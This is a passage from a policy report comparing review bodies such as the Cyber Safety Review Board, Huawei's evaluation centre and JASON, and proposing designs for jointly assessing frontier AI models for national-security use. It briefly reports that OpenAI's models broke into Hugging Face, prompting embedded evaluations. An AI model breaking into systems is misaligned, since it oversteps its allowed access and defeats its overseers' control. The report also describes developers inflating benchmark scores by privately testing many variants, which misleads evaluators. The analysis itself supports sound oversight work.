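The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to confirm users' identities. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021. A separate flaw made its systems also accept the key for government and business accounts, so the hackers could forge credentials for them. The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, using detailed access records that the department had paid extra for.

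The board collected evidence from Microsoft, the victims, security researchers and rival cloud companies, and published its report in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had changed its old keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic system to replace the manual one. Other cloud companies had protections against this kind of attack that Microsoft lacked.

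The board found that Microsoft had been slow to correct its public account of the attack. In September 2023 the company said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It later admitted to the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key.

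Voluntary cooperation worked surprisingly well in the Microsoft review. The board said Microsoft had cooperated fully, and the company's evidence supported a very critical report. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the US government, and some of the victims were senior officials, so refusing would have been risky. A company with fewer government customers could have refused more easily. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress had not done so by the time the board's members lost their seats.

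The board took care to limit conflicts of interest involving Microsoft's competitors but did not eliminate them. Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, stood aside from the inquiry. Dmitri Alperovitch, who took over as acting deputy chairman, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another competitor, but had left it in 2020. Rival companies also supplied evidence about their own protections. This gave the board a standard for judging Microsoft, but it also gave those companies a chance to look good at Microsoft's expense. The main facts, such as the old key and the uncorrected statement, did not depend on rivals' evidence.

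Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft said it would carry out the recommendations that applied to it, and it tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. These commitments were substantial, but the board had no power to check whether the company kept them.

### The dismissals of January 2025

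By the end of 2024 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into several American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. He wrote in a memo that he was doing so to eliminate the misuse of resources and put national security first. The board had not published anything on Salt Typhoon.

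The order covered every committee, so there is little reason to think it was aimed at this inquiry, but it still halted the work. The stated reason fits the case poorly, since the board was studying one of the most serious known intrusions into American networks. Democratic senators later asked the department to re-establish the board. The board existed under a presidential order rather than a statute of its own, so the administration had no duty to fill the seats or finish the inquiry.

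### Before use or after failure

An examiner who starts before a failure can prevent it, but has to guess which flaws matter. The Huawei centre reported hundreds of issues in a year, and as far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the critical ones it found in 2019. The Cyber Safety Review Board could start from one failure, with known victims and losses, and trace the decisions that led to it. It learned things about Microsoft's culture and management that would have been difficult to learn from reading code. But the attackers had already taken the emails, and Microsoft no longer had the records that might have shown how they got the key.

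The two kinds of review would also have found different things. A team like the Huawei examiners, working inside Microsoft, might well have noticed a signing key that was two years out of date. They would have been less likely to learn how much the State Department's security depended on a logging feature that many customers did not buy, because that was a fact about the customer.

A company that pays its own examiners can let them see almost everything, because they are employees and the information stays inside the company. It also controls their budget, their legal authority and the speed of deliveries. A company that volunteers evidence to a board of officials and rivals gives up most of that control, but it will be more careful about what it hands over. An AI developer might show a reviewer it employs the full record of how it trained a model, but give only a summary to a panel that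 includes a competitor's engineer. If that engineer is recused, as Adkins was, the developer has less to fear, but the panel loses someone who knows how such systems fail.

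## The review bodies compared

Reviewers can be independent of one party but vulnerable to another, so a fair comparison must examine each source of control separately. Huawei paid its examiners, yet they exposed its careless engineering. Microsoft could not remove the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board who criticised it, but a government official removed them during their next inquiry.

### Measuring independence, access and track record

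Reviewers' independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who sets their questions and who can dismiss them. They are independent in each respect if neither the people they review nor the people they advise control that decision.

A body that tests AI also needs computers, money and models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates control of these resources from the power to design a test. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of them running the models. In the cases studied, evaluators who designed tests without controlling the resources never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the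 ability to repeat and continue tests. The finding still describes the position of a cleared panel that needs an agency's permission to put its questions to the model, however good those questions are.

One test of reviewers' access is what they can do when somebody refuses to show them something. Those with a legal right can cite the statute, those with a contract can claim what it promises, and those who rely on goodwill can only complain or leave. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside reviewers of frontier AI mostly rely on goodwill. Developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. From 2028 an Illinois law will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, but the developers will still hire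 the auditors.

The terms of access can also restrict what reviewers say. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and its report needed OpenAI's approval. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Almost every conclusion of a joint assessment would depend on non-public information.

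A review body's track record includes both the accuracy of its judgments and whether officials followed its advice, and these often diverge. The General Advisory Committee's forecast about the hydrogen bomb was correct, but officials rejected its advice against building it. Officials followed the biosecurity board's advice on the bird flu papers, though nobody knows whether that advice was right.

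### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, which the industry brings about on purpose. Someone who alleges capture should therefore provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
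- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift

The test for capture is demanding. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railway president that the commission supervising the railways would come to take the "railroad view of things". Olney was making a prediction, as Carpenter and Moss point out, though critics have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Softened findings, hand-picked members and missing files are also signs of capture but don't prove it.

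Among the older cases, the bomber missile that stayed on alert for about 16 years after people first raised concerns comes closest to passing the test. The delay departed from a definite standard, the safety limits of 1968. The armed services dominated the safety committees, but nobody has shown that they packed the committees in order to delay repairs. Team B fails for different reasons. Its organisers admitted choosing members for their views, but they did so only once, and Team B's effect on later estimates is disputed.

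The requirement of intent also excludes cases where nobody applies pressure but reviewers go easier on companies because they need to be invited back. This can happen even when reviewers are open about their methods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about the AI agents they use internally. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected the project. It let companies withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Those omissions may have been good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some capture, but they think people currently diagnose capture far too often.

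They also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still benefits from the compromised regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Evidence that a company influenced its reviewers is therefore a reason to reform the review, but not necessarily to end it.

### Fifteen arrangements side by side

The entries on capture are warning signs only.

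| Body | Independence | Access | Signs of capture | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | President appointed; statute protected it | Wide, through the commission | None clear | Good forecast; advice rejected |
| Warhead assessments | Designers and users judge their own weapons; a rival laboratory checks | Nearly complete | Services ran the safety committees | Few known misses; slow repairs |
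| Drell panel | Congress requested it | Promised cooperation | One former laboratory director | Most concerns resolved; users kept control |
| JASON | Picks its own members; needs a sponsor | Sponsors' goodwill | Some members shared a view beforehand | Some advice adopted; much still secret |
| Defense Science Board | Secretary appointed and dismissed | Pentagon's goodwill | Members from defence companies | Hard to trace |
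| Reactor safeguards committee | Regulator appoints; statute protects it | Licence applications; Navy's goodwill | None clear | Missed the fault that melted the fuel |
| Defense nuclear safety board | President and Senate appoint | Legal right, now disputed | None clear | Promises accepted, then delayed |
| Team B | Chosen for its views | Secret data with gaps | Selective membership | Poor forecasts; disputed influence |
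| Physicists' beam weapon panel | Professional society appointed | Pentagon's goodwill | None; officials cut the text | Main finding held up |
| Biosecurity board | Health Secretary appoints; research funder runs its office | Briefing chosen by officials | Alleged bias in agenda | Advice followed; accuracy unknown |
| Huawei centre | Huawei paid; GCHQ led senior appointments | Huawei's consent | Late deliveries | Real flaws found; partial repairs |
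| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security ran it | Companies' goodwill | Rivals among members | Microsoft accepted its findings |
| NNSA tests of Claude | Agency tests; developer supplies the model | Each side's consent | Results unpublished | Classifier in use; accuracy uncertain |
| Pentagon's use of Claude and OpenAI models | Buyer and sellers judge their own work | Contract | Supplier excluded after a dispute | No joint findings published |
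| NSA benchmark | NSA's director sets and may apply the threshold | Voluntary in form | NSA can use what it tests | Secret |

### Does independence reduce access?

Some cases fit the expectation that officials and companies show more to reviewers they control. The President's appointees on the General Advisory Committee had all the access they could want, and Huawei's employees could look through its internal list of defects.

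Several other cases contradict the claim. Team B's organisers chose its members, yet the Navy kept much of the submarine evidence from them. The physicists' own society chose the beam weapon panel, and the Pentagon still gave the panel secret information. The Department of Energy cannot appoint members of the defence nuclear safety board, but the board has had the strongest right of access of all and reported no refusals for the first half of 2025. METR's spring project had more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations.

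A close working relationship does not guarantee access either. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon's model but could not see how it performed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved.

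Access seems to depend more on what the holder of the information would lose by refusing. Microsoft had government customers to keep, and the missile defence office wanted physicists to take its programme seriously. A holder with little to lose can give less access than it publicly promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four groups, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

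Apollo Research, one of the four groups, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This lets readers allow for what the evaluators did not see. The biosecurity board's dissenting member was less free to explain what was wrong with the board's secret briefing.

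### Publication, a duty to answer, and expertise

Sandia's engineers had understood the problem with the bomber missile for years, but the Secretary of Defense took the missile off alert only after the problem became public. Microsoft corrected its account of the stolen key only when the Cyber Safety Review Board was about to publish. In both cases, the people who had to act would have preferred not to, and publicity made it harder for them to delay.

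But private advice has sometimes been enough. The Pentagon cancelled an electric gun after JASON found it impractical, and the NSA issued new guidance after Anthropic and OpenAI privately reported weaknesses in encryption. A duty to answer has also failed, as when the Department of Energy accepted a formal recommendation on its safety rules and then delivered none of the promised work for years. Judging by these cases, publication and a duty to answer help most when advice is unwelcome, but they do not guarantee action.

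Neither can replace expertise. A duty to publish would have made Team B's forecast of 500 bombers public sooner, but it would not have made the forecast more accurate.

### Does the payer decide the findings?

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and some audits sold for less than the measurements would have cost. Independent readings showed that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

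For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency rechecked some of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance became 80% less likely, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. But the researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone.

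The Huawei centre shows that reviewers do not always flatter whoever pays them, probably because Huawei could not shop around. It had one laboratory, and the government and the network operators also received the laboratory's findings. By contrast, a plant in Gujarat could look for a more lenient auditor, and the regulator barely checked the reports. The ability to replace a reviewer quietly may therefore matter more than who pays the reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard terms that would stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

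There is little direct evidence on AI evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which developers pay the evaluator for extra attempts at a test and early access to new tests. Market concentration rose when simple rules controlled the simulated companies and fell when language models did, but neither result was statistically firm. The simulation did not cover classified defence work.

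Developers can also distort results even when every evaluator is honest. Dave and colleagues cite Meta's private testing of 27 variants on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and the scores have normally distributed random error, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Joint assessors would need to know how many versions a developer had tried, as well as how the chosen one scored.

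### Dismissals, vacancies and lost contracts

Officials weakened four of the twelve older bodies. They dismissed the members of the Defense Science Board and the Cyber Safety Review Board, left seats empty on the defence nuclear safety board, and twice dropped JASON's main contract. In a fifth case, they withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after he had left the General Advisory Committee.

A statute gives a review body only limited protection. The defence nuclear safety board's statute kept it in existence but did not fill its seats. JASON had no statute and recovered both times because it still had supporters in government. The reactor safeguards committee, which has had a legal basis since 1957, is a better example of legislation helping. Its work is tied to licence applications, so a government that left it unable to function would also delay reactor licensing.

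No company removed any of these reviewers. Companies can delay deliveries and narrow access, but governments hold the appointments, clearances and contracts.

### Capture from two sides

Reviewers in a joint body would face pressure from both developers and agencies. A developer could offer them future jobs, better access or paid work, and could choose which test results to share. An agency could decide who gets a clearance, which missions the reviewers may study and whether the body continues.

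Most proposals for AI evaluators focus on developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own the evaluators nor do other significant business with them, that payment not depend on the findings, and that funding continue even if the conclusions are unfavorable. These conditions would not stop an agency from withdrawing a critic's clearance. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of political influence, but the safeguards it lists alongside that warning (financial disclosure, standard terms and cooling-off periods between jobs) deal with companies.

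Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition of capture mainly with industry in mind, though they note that other interests can capture regulation too. Applying it to an agency is awkward because the agency is supposed to represent the public, and its staff may sincerely believe that getting a model quickly serves national security. Critics would have to show that the agency had made the assessment depart from a standard it had already accepted, such as a maximum failure rate for a particular use.

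The two pressures can compound each other. A developer that wants a sale has a reason to understate how often its model fails, and an agency that wants the model has a reason to understate the damage. If each figure is half what it should be, the expected loss, which is their product, comes out at a quarter of its true value. The interests diverge when the two sides quarrel. The Pentagon had a reason to exaggerate the danger from Anthropic once it wanted to exclude the company, and the NSA might overstate a model's hacking ability if a higher rating gave it earlier access. A review body usually has to correct for optimism from both sides, but it may occasionally have to correct for exaggerated risk from one of them.

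### Limits of the historical evidence

One well-documented exception can disprove the claim that paid reviewers always flatter or that secret advice never works, but these fifteen arrangements cannot show how often paid reviewers flatter or secret advice works. Three are too new to have much of a record, and eleven of the other twelve are American. The cases are also not independent, because some people took part in more than one. John Foster helped to prompt the Team B exercise and later sat on the Drell panel, and Sidney Drell chaired that panel and led a JASON study.

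Even research on ordinary regulators, which publish far more than cleared review bodies, has long relied on weak evidence. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* quotes Richard Posner's 1974 complaint that empirical work on capture "has not been systematic". Secrecy makes the evidence on cleared bodies even weaker. Most of JASON's reports were classified, so a mistake in one may never come to light.

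Successes also go unrecorded. If weapon designers correct their own errors while preparing for a review, the official record shows only that the reviewers found nothing.

The disputes that become public can also create a pattern that isn't there. Imagine 100 review bodies, half of them independent, and suppose that half of each group has good access, so independence makes no difference. Independent reviewers with poor access tend to protest, so historians hear of 80% of those bodies but only 20% of the rest:

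| | Actual number | Number historians know of |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, poor access | 25 | 20 |
| Independent, good access | 25 | 5 |
| Dependent, poor access | 25 | 5 |
| Dependent, good access | 25 | 5 |

Independence does not reduce reviewers' access, although a careful reader would conclude that it does from the bodies that historians know of. Among these, 80% of the independent bodies had poor access, compared with 50% of the dependent ones.

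## Designs for a joint assessment body for AI

The older review bodies suggest five ways to organise a joint assessment of AI. The designs differ mainly in who may see both the developer's failure records and the agency's missions, and in who acts on the result.

| Design | Who sees the developer's failure records | Who sees the agency's missions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff in an agency team | The company's cleared engineers | The same engineers, for missions the agency opens to them | An agency official |
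| Cleared centre inside the developer | The centre's staff | The centre's staff, in whatever detail the agency sends | An oversight board judges the findings; the agency decides on use |
| Federally funded research centre | The centre's staff, on terms agreed with the developer | The centre's staff, on the sponsor's terms | The sponsoring agency |
| Statutory board | Members and staff, by legal right | Members and staff, by legal right | The agency's head, who must answer the board's advice |
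| Two separate teams | Both teams | Both teams | A senior official who reads both reports |

The fastest design to set up would be for an agency to give a developer's engineers security clearances and add them to its own testing team. This would need no new organisation, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon already provides for cleared researchers. The most likely failure is divided loyalty, because the engineers' employer wants to sell the model, while the agency wants to use it and can revoke their clearances. The engineers also can't describe the faults they find to the uncleared colleagues who train the next version, so the same faults may recur.

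A cleared centre inside the developer would copy Huawei's laboratory in Banbury, which had wide access to company records but depended on the company. A developer that disliked the centre's findings could reassign its computers to training the next model. The government can limit this risk by choosing the centre's head and writing a minimum amount of computing time into the contract. But an agency may not want to send details of its missions to a building that a supplier owns. Without those details, the centre would understand the model's failures well but know little about how they would affect the agency's work.

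Congress could instead create a board with a legal right to both kinds of record. A statute would protect the assessment from officials who want to move faster. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) listed testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". It also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Officials could therefore waive an assessment required only by department policy without a vote in Congress.

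The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is similarly exposed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* recommends that Congress authorise the centre by statute and give it at least $84 million a year.

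A statutory board would be most likely to fail in the ways the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has, through empty seats and unanswered requests. Congress would have to pass a law to create the board, and that law could reduce both problems by letting members serve until their successors arrive and by setting deadlines for providing documents. The Congressional Research Service points to a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. That requirement would not by itself give anyone a right to see an agency's missions.

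Under the last design, two teams assess the same model separately and then review each other's work, as Los Alamos and Livermore do with warheads. One team could include the developer's engineers and the other could rely on outsiders. This has an advantage that a single team cannot offer, because the overlap between the two lists of flaws gives a rough idea of how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists. The second team found a share *m*/*a* of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the total is:

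N = b ÷ (m/a) = ab/m

If the teams find 30 and 20 flaws, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will find the flaws that are easy to find. Ecologists use the same method, with the same weakness, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The design needs twice as many experts, and there may not be enough. Over time, the teams may also develop the same blind spots, as the National Academies feared the weapons laboratories would.

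### The research-centre proposal

In October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu proposed using federally funded research centres to strengthen the NSA's classified benchmark. These centres are non-profit institutes that work for a government sponsor and accept limits on outside work. Liu was concerned that the NSA director both set the threshold and applied it.

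Liu named four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in Executive Order 14409 write the classified benchmark.
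2. A developer volunteers a model, the Pentagon gives a research centre the task, and the developer gives the centre access under confidentiality terms.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report on whether the model exceeds each standard, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision, with that report on record.

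The third possible verdict would suit a model so close to the threshold that luck could decide the result.

The full text, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. If the money is not available, the Pentagon could begin with a smaller one-year pilot. The estimated staff would be:

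| Work | Staff-years |
|---|---|
| Running 15–30 evaluations a year | 20–30 |
| Building secure computers and networks | 12–18 |
| Writing and delivering reports | 6–10 |
| Total | 38–58 |

Liu calls the staffing estimate very general and hypothetical because the Pentagon does not publish how much of this work each centre does. Congress limits the Pentagon to 6,053 staff-years across all such centres, so the scheme would need less than 1% of that limit. Dividing the later yearly cost by the number of evaluations gives $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation.

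Thirty evaluations a year is not many. Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. At that pace, the two companies alone would need about 19 evaluations a year, even without separate tests of each model for each agency's work.

The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria, after public comment, for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. This would cost $2.5 million at first and then less than $1 million a year. Partners would have to show that they protect critical infrastructure, can keep a model secure, will log their use of it, and offer a public benefit to match their commercial advantage.

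Liu's main precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors test a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. Liu answers the objection that an extra assessor takes time by noting that the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. GAO has criticised such centres for weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition, and work that spreads beyond their purpose. Liu replies that these are problems of cost and governance, which do not much reduce the quality of the technical work. Liu thinks the Commerce centre's budget is too small for it to test enough models in 30 days, and adds that the centre is not one of the national security bodies that the order puts in charge.

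The centres would be well protected from developers, who could not pay them, but much less independent of the government. Agencies with duties under the order sponsor all four, and a centre that repeatedly embarrassed its sponsor might receive less work. The most likely failure is therefore that a centre would assess the agency less strictly than the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. That would separate the assessor from the military user, but the assessor would then have to ask the military for classified information.

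Liu's proposal keeps the benchmark's focus on cyber misuse, so as written it is not a joint assessment. The same centres could assess the consequences of a model's mistakes if the task order also required the developer's incident records and the agency's mission conditions.

### Three ways to exchange secrets

All of these designs require bringing a secret model and secret missions together. The most direct way is to put the model on a classified system, as Anthropic did for the NNSA and the Pentagon, so that testers can use real files. But the developer then has to trust someone else to secure its weights, and its uncleared engineers learn only what the testers choose to tell them.

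An agency can instead release a sanitised description of its missions, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the weapon secrets behind it. Hundreds of uncleared engineers could then work on the problem. But the agency may leave out the detail that makes the model fail. To check, it can compare how often the model misses warnings in tests the developer built from the description and in the agency's real files. If the model misses 1% in the tests and 8% in the files, the description has left out something important.

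The third way is to run secret tests on a secret model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Before sending anything, both sides use a check called attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the program they approved. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, the agency sends its encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs secrecy on both sides, and that existing methods protect the evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

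OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, a researcher first wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the data. Staff at both organisations read and approved the code, and the enclave then ran it on the protected versions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 71 seconds of computing time.

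The protected versions were also stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test and run it, but not that an enclave could keep valuable secrets safe. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warned that a large model spread over many chips might leak information through the timing of messages between the chips.

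A test with real secrets followed in August 2026, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends the method for sensitive tests by government bodies. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides.

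Both tests ran on commercial clouds. To use classified files, an agency would need to run the enclave on a system its security officials had approved for that purpose, which neither test tried. An enclave also hides a model's failures from its developer, who is best able to explain them. If a model missed 24 warnings, the developer would learn the number but not see the warnings. Enclaves therefore suit a final examination better than the earlier work of finding out why a model fails.

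### A worked example: sorting threat warnings

Suppose an agency that protects embassies receives 200,000 reports a year, and about 400 of them contain a real warning that somebody should act on within hours. The agency wants a model to mark urgent reports for its analysts and file the rest, which few people will ever read. The example and its numbers are invented.

The agency first writes down the mission conditions, as the armed forces do for a warhead in the stockpile-to-target sequence. It lists the kinds of report it receives, their languages and lengths, how garbled they are, and who might plant false ones. It also rates the losses, counting a missed warning in a written report as 1 and a missed warning in an intercepted phone call as 10, because the calls tend to concern imminent attacks.

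The developer replies with a catalogue of the model's failures, which lists each behaviour, the conditions that trigger it, and how often it occurred in the company's own tests. This model tends to drop negatives from noisy speech and gives too little weight to the end of a long document. Cleared staff from both sides then match the catalogue to the mission conditions. An analyst explains that field officers put their most urgent remarks on the last page, so the fault with long documents matters more than the developer had thought.

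They agree on limits before testing. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends writing acceptable failure rates into the test plan in advance and comparing the results with them when deciding on deployment. Otherwise, an agency that already wants a model can decide that whatever rate it measured is good enough. Their plan requires the testers to be 95% confident that the model misses no more than 2% of the warnings in each type of report. It also limits how many harmless reports the model may mark as urgent, because a model could avoid missing any warnings by marking every report urgent.

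The team then uses 1,300 warnings to test the model on the classified network. Some are old warnings from the agency's files, and the developer's engineers helped write others to target the faults in the catalogue. Without the model, analysts reading in a hurry miss 3% of each type of warning.

| Type of report | Warnings a year | Missed in tests | Upper bound on miss rate (95%) | Loss per miss | Yearly loss, model | Yearly loss, analysts |
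|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 300 | 3 of 600 | 1.3% | 1 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Machine-translated | 80 | 2 of 400 | 1.6% | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Intercepted calls | 20 | 24 of 300 | 11% | 10 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| All | 400 | | | | 17.9 | 17.4 |

The joint estimate avoids the covariance error by multiplying the number of warnings, the measured miss rate and the loss separately for each type. The model fails the limit on calls, and its total loss is slightly higher than the analysts', although it would miss only 3.5 warnings a year compared with their 12. If the model sorts the written reports and analysts handle the calls, the yearly loss falls to 7.9.

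One of the developer's engineers disagrees with the result for translated reports. The tests covered six languages, but the agency will soon need a seventh, and the engineer expects it to push the miss rate above 2%. The engineer writes a page explaining why and naming the test that would settle it. The page goes to the deciding official without changes, as the weapons laboratory directors' letters go to the President.

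The agency's deputy director makes and signs the decision, so one person will have to defend it later. The deputy director lets the model sort written reports in the six tested languages for 90 days and sends all calls, and written reports in other languages, to analysts. The deputy director also answers the dissent in writing.

The agency also has to watch for failures while the model is in use. Each week it plants old warnings among the incoming reports and counts how many reach an analyst. Rereading a random 1% of the filed reports would catch a missed warning only roughly once every 50 years, because the model should miss only about 1.9 written warnings a year.

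An unclassified summary names the model and its version, describes the use in general terms, gives the number of tests, the limits and the restrictions, and notes that there was a dissent. It leaves out the languages and sources. It should also omit that the model performs poorly on noisy calls, because an adversary could exploit that. Officials may resist publishing even this summary, since they have refused to publish the framework for the NSA's tests.

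Eight weeks later the developer offers a new version and an updated catalogue. The team reruns all 1,300 tests, which takes hours, and writes new ones for the faults added to the catalogue. The new version misses only one of the 300 calls but 15 of the 600 typed reports, or 2.5%. The agency can use it for calls and keep the old version for typed reports, if the developer still supports the old one. If the team had tested only how the new version handles speech, which the developer had set out to improve, it would have missed the new problem with typed reports.

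### Clearances and foreign researchers

A team that already has its clearances could plausibly finish such a renewed review within weeks, but assembling the team takes much longer. According to ClearanceJobs, an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's official *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives only 60 days for Top Secret, but that figure covers only the investigation stage of the fastest 90% of cases.

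According to 新智元, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 28 May could expect it in late January 2027. At the same pace, four Opus models newer than 4.8 would be out by then. Customers also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in use, based on data from Vercel, which hosts web applications. Agencies probably switch more slowly than Vercel's customers, but the Pentagon's strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of public release.

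Clearances may not get faster soon. GAO found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer on average in fiscal year 2025 than in 2022. The Performance Accountability Council reports that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. But the Pentagon takes only about two days to accept someone another part of the department has already vetted. A government that wants to assess new models quickly should therefore clear people before it knows which models they will examine. Rosen and Covino propose a reserve of vetted experts that the government could call on.

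Researchers who are not American citizens usually cannot get a security clearance. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 lets an agency give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project, but only if the United States could release that information to the person's country. Most foreign researchers will have to help without such access, by writing the failure catalogue and building tests from a sanitised description.

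Allied governments could supply cleared experts, but their access to the models is uncertain. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process knows whether the American testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

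### Conflicts of interest, trade secrets and antitrust law

A joint body needs the developer's engineers to explain how a model fails, but they should not vote on whether it is good enough. Neither should an agency official whose programme depends on the model. Both can give evidence and record a dissent. A competitor's engineer would have a different conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. A joint body could avoid this by assigning the assessors itself, though it would have few to choose from if only a few dozen qualified people had clearances.

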